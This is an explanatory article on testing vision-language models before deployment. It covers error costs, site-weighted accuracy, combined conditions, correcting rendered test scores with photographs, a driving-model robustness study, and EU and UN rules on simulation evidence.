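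Two miscounts of the same size can have very different costs. Suppose workers use the model's count to top up each box to 12 brackets. If the model counts one too few, the customer gets a spare bracket, which costs the factory 10 cents. If it counts one too many, the box goes out one bracket short and the complaint costs $20. Model A overcounts 4% of boxes and undercounts 1%, while Model B overcounts 1% and undercounts 9%. For every 1,000 boxes, A's errors cost $801 and B's cost $209, so B is the better choice even though it makes twice as many errors. Operating conditions can also change which error is more common, as blur and overlap did for Llama 4 Scout.

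### One model at two sites

If a test gives a separate accuracy for each condition, the accuracy to expect at a site is the weighted average

A = Σ wₖ · aₖ

Here aₖ is the accuracy under condition k, and wₖ is the share of the site's pictures taken under that condition. Suppose two sites are considering a model that is right on 95% of pictures at near range, 85% at middle range and 60% at far range.

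| Site | Near | Middle | Far | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small workshop | 70% | 25% | 5% | 90.8% |
| Large warehouse | 30% | 40% | 30% | 80.5% |

If both sites need 90%, the model is ready for the workshop but not the warehouse. On a benchmark with equal numbers of pictures at each range, it would score 80%, which is close to the warehouse's figure by coincidence and almost 11 points below the workshop's.

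A site can estimate its shares from a few hundred pictures drawn at random over several weeks, but the shares can change after the purchase. Expected accuracy falls by 0.35 points for each percentage point of pictures that moves from near to far range. If the workshop rearranges its shelves and the far share rises from 5% to 20% while the near share falls by the same amount, its expected accuracy drops to 85.5%, even though the model hasn't changed.

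Weighting by frequency alone can still hide a serious weakness. In the workshop, far-range pictures produce only about a fifth of the errors. But if the system warns a forklift driver about people ahead, an error at far range might do ten times as much harm as any other, because it leaves too little room to brake. Far-range pictures, only 5% of the total, would then account for almost three-quarters of the harm, and the 60% accuracy at far range would matter far more than the 90.8% average.

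### Conditions that arrive together

A model can pass a test of each condition separately and still fail when the conditions occur together. For example, a bracket might be 60 pixels wide in an image taken from one metre away and 15 pixels wide from four metres, and the model might need about 10 pixels of that width to be visible. The model would pass a distance test at four metres. It would also pass an occlusion test at one metre with two-thirds of the bracket's width hidden, because 20 pixels would remain visible. At four metres with two-thirds hidden, only 5 pixels would remain, and the model would miss the bracket. Darkness makes this worse, because a model probably needs more pixels when the bracket hardly stands out from the background.

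Such combinations are also more common than you would expect from their separate frequencies. Suppose 20% of a site's pictures show distant objects, 30% are dark and 25% show partly hidden objects. If these conditions were independent, all three would coincide in only 1.5% of pictures. But at a loading bay where trucks queue far from the camera at night, one behind another, they could coincide in up to 20%.

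One condition often causes another. A camera in the dark needs settings that add blur or noise, and rain both darkens the scene and leaves drops on the lens. Most of the flawed photographs in the study by Garg and colleagues had more than one flaw. In the robot tests by Fei and colleagues, blur and a moved camera together did more harm than expected from their separate effects.

Rendering has a clear advantage over photography for testing combinations of conditions. Five levels each of distance, light, blur and occlusion make 625 combinations, so a test with 40 pictures per combination needs 25,000 pictures. At the price Arnould and colleagues paid for GPT-4.1, the test would cost about $50 in fees, plus the computer time for rendering. Staging that many photographs would take months. A tester can reduce the number by leaving out combinations that never occur at the site, but has to know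 which factors interact. An interviewee in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes this as an open problem for carmakers, who need to find out which difficult situations they must test together and which they can test separately.

### Correcting renders with a few photographs

A large rendered test gives a precise answer about renders, while a small set of photographs gives an imprecise answer about the real site. A tester who has both can use paired scenes to correct the rendered score:

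corrected accuracy = R + (P_pairs − R_pairs)

The corrected accuracy is R + (P_pairs − R_pairs), where R is the accuracy on all renders, and P_pairs and R_pairs are the accuracies on the photographs and renders of the paired scenes. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Suppose a model is right on 82% of 10,000 renders. On 200 paired scenes, it is right on 80% of the renders and 70% of the photographs. Its corrected accuracy is 82 + (70 − 80) = 72%.

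The paired scenes were slightly harder than average, judging by the model's scores of 80% on their renders and 82% on all renders, so the corrected score is two points higher than the score on the photographs alone.

The 10,000 renders add surprisingly little precision, however. The variance of the corrected accuracy is

R(1 − R)/N + (d − δ²)/n

where N is the number of renders, n the number of pairs, d the share of pairs in which the model is right on one version and wrong on the other, and δ the average difference between the two versions. If 20% of the pairs disagree,

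0.82 × 0.18/10,000 + (0.20 − 0.10²)/200 ≈ 0.000015 + 0.00095 = 0.000965.

The square root times 1.96 gives a margin of error of ±6.1 points. The 200 photographs alone would give a margin of ±6.4 points. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs, so even a million renders would reduce the margin only to ±6.0. The tester would need about 18 more photographs to get from ±6.4 to ±6.1 without any renders.

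The renders are far more useful when the two versions agree more closely. If only 10% of the pairs disagree, the smallest share possible with these scores, the margin falls to ±4.2 points, about what 250 extra photographs would achieve. If the model's errors on renders and photographs are unrelated, 38% of the pairs will disagree and the margin grows to ±8.5 points, so the correction makes the estimate less precise. A tester can reduce this risk by applying only part of the two-point adjustment. With 20% disagreement, the best fraction is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 71.1% with a margin of ±5.6.

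The correction works only if the pairs are a fair sample of the conditions that are both covered by the renders and expected at the site. Pairs photographed in good light can't be used to estimate the gap between renders and photographs in the dark. Estimating the gap separately for near, middle and far range would split the 200 pairs into groups of about 67, with a margin of about ±10 points on each estimate.

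### What 300 successes show

Some tasks tolerate so few errors that an estimate with a margin of several points is useless. For these, the tester may run real trials until a failure occurs or the budget runs out. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 real trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. On a line that packs 10,000 boxes a day, that allows up to about 100 wrong boxes a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and bringing the limit back down to 1% would take about 470 trials in total, with no further failures.

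The trials also have to be independent and typical of the site. If a camera takes 300 pictures of one heap that is easy to count, 300 correct counts amount to little more than one success. If developers correct a failure and then repeat the same 300 trials, a perfect result shows mainly that they fixed that failure.

For rare and dangerous situations, even 300 real trials may be impractical. Suppose a test car encounters a child running out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 km. It would have to drive about 30 million km for 300 such encounters, and nobody should stage them with real children. A 3D program can produce 300 versions in an afternoon, with different light, distances and clothing. If the model misses the child in many of them, engineers have found a possible weakness that they can examine with a dummy on a test track.

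A perfect result is less informative. If the model detects the child in all 30,000 renders, its failure rate on such renders is very probably below one in 10,000, but this puts no upper bound on its failure rate on roads. In Hickok's robot trials, 45% of the attempts that succeeded in the simulator failed on the physical arm. A failure on renders can also mislead, because an odd texture or a badly modelled shadow may have caused it. Important failures should therefore be checked in real conditions too, since a buyer who relies on renders alone could reject a good model.

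### Driving with glare, fog and a dirty lens

Driving has all of these difficulties, since conditions vary widely, errors can kill, and the worst situations are rare. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with up to 10 billion parameters. Two of them, DriveFusionQA-4B and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B, were built for driving. The researchers took the pictures from four sets of driving questions and digitally added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches that imitate a partly covered lens.

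Accuracy fell most clearly on NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of 1,117 questions about pictures from several cameras on a car. The questions ask, for example, whether an object is present or how many there are.

| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens partly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
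| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |

Glare lowered Qwen's score by 12.6 points but left DriveFusionQA's almost unchanged, so DriveFusionQA, the weakest model on clean pictures, did better than Qwen and Gemma under glare. In a mix of clean pictures and pictures with glare this strong, Qwen would still be more accurate overall than DriveFusionQA unless about half the pictures had glare. None of the five models exceeds 50% accuracy even on clean pictures, so none is accurate enough to answer such questions in a moving car.

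A small drop can be misleading, as the other sets of questions show. On DrivingVQA, which uses questions from French driving theory tests, no alteration lowered any model's score by more than 2.2 points. But the models scored only 45.5% to 55.8% on the clean pictures, with two to four options per question, and they may be able to answer some questions from knowledge of traffic rules, without the picture. On STRIDE-QA Bench, which asks for quantities such as distances, the best model was right only 18.1% of the time on clean pictures, so there was little room for glare or fog to lower its score. The fourth set has only 50 questions, so Qwen's rise from 42% to 50% under glare is a difference of four answers.

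Mammen and colleagues also examined whether the models became less confident as they made more errors. A car could use low confidence as a signal to slow down or hand over control. Under glare, Qwen's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points on NuScenes-QA-mini. Its accuracy fell from 42% to 30%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 92% on clean pictures and 93% under glare. The same calculation gives about 93% for Gemma in both conditions. A car relying on these confidence values would have had no warning that glare had made the answers worse.

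The researchers then tried a method that emphasises the parts of a picture that the model already attends to most. It recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points that Qwen had lost to glare, but it made LLaVA-OneVision less accurate on the same questions. The method usually added less than a second per answer, but it added about three seconds for DriveFusionQA on STRIDE-QA Bench, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 42 metres.

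These results can't predict accuracy on a foggy road. The software adds one kind of damage at a time, whereas a drive into low sun on a wet road can combine glare, reflections and a dirty windscreen. The software's fog also doesn't get thicker with distance. Neither did the computed fog in tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, which proved a poor guide to real fog.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, had already built a larger test, DriveBench, with 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions. Its 17 settings include clean pictures, damaged pictures and questions with no picture. According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), DriveBench showed that VLMs often gave plausible answers without using the picture properly. In one set of multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, the correct answer was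 "Going Straight" about 78.6% of the time, so a program that always gave this answer would get that score with or without a picture, but would get every turn wrong.

Mammen and colleagues found that models could still make some use of damaged pictures, but that the models' confidence often failed to reflect whether their answers were correct. Both findings are reasons to report the models' score without pictures next to any result for fog or glare, and to check rare answers, such as turning or braking, separately.

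### What regulators ask of simulated evidence

Carmakers already use simulation to support applications for approval, so regulators have had to decide when to trust it. The most detailed binding rules are in the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles. They require a "credibility assessment" of the simulation, in which the manufacturer documents how it manages the software, the expertise of its staff, what the simulation is for, the data behind it, and how well it matches reality.

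The last part resembles the comparison of renders with photographs. The manufacturer chooses measures, such as the system's object detection rate, and compares their values in simulation and in the real world. It can validate the camera model on its own or the whole chain of camera, surroundings and vehicle. The scenarios have to cover as much as possible of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to drive itself. Comparing simulated and real pictures only in sunshine would not meet this requirement for a vehicle that also drives itself in rain.

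The regulation requires the manufacturer to define how far the simulation may differ from reality, justify that tolerance for the purpose of the test, and show that the simulation meets it. The regulation sets no numerical limit itself, which makes sense because a tolerance that suits a parking manoeuvre may be far too loose for a motorway. But this also lets the company seeking approval propose its own pass mark. As a safeguard, the approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests.

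The manufacturer also has to estimate the uncertainty in the simulated results and add safety margins where necessary. A cautious buyer of the model with a corrected accuracy of 72% ± 6.1 points would plan for about 66%.

After approval, the manufacturer must report each year on how the vehicles perform on the road and show that this is consistent with the performance assessed before sale. It must report certain serious problems within a month. Few VLM buyers compare performance in use with earlier test results, although a factory could do so by counting a random sample of boxes by hand each week.

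These EU rules are in force. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them to add requirements for automated valet parking, but left the rules on simulation unchanged. One of its test scenarios is a useful example of combined conditions, in which the car has to stop for the smallest object it is designed to detect when that object is on its path, behind a curve and on a ramp.

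The United Nations has adopted similar principles for driver-assistance systems, in which a human remains responsible. The regulation's annex on simulation mostly recommends what the EU rules for automated vehicles require. However, the regulation does require public-road checks, which must cover different times of day and approach the system's declared limits, for instance through changes in visibility. Manufacturers may add evidence from virtual tests, and they must supply evidence from their own validation for relevant situations that do not arise during the drive.

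In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools are credible and support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. According to a United Nations notice dated 30 July 2026, the countries in the underlying agreement have six months to object to one of the two texts, draft UN Regulation No. 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

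According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new UN rules put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail criteria. London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft of the companion text requires the quality of the simulation to be proportionate to the risk but sets no particular level of realism. The draft also requires manufacturers to explain discrepancies between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and would benefit from stricter demands on simulation.

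The EU AI Act applies to a much wider range of products and is less specific about testing. It largely leaves cars to their own approval rules. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain machines, Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider defines in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors that arise from the system's surroundings, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy. Article 60 allows providers of some high-risk systems to test them in real-world conditions before sale, under a plan that the authorities approve, but the Act does not require every provider to do so. It also has no equivalent of the credibility assessment for car simulations.

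A VLM that only counts brackets would probably not be high-risk under the Act, but one that stops a robot arm when a person comes near might be. The requirements in Articles 9 and 15 do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment postponing the high-risk obligations entered into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Until then, a factory that wants evidence from its own belt, under its own lighting, has to require it in the purchase contract.
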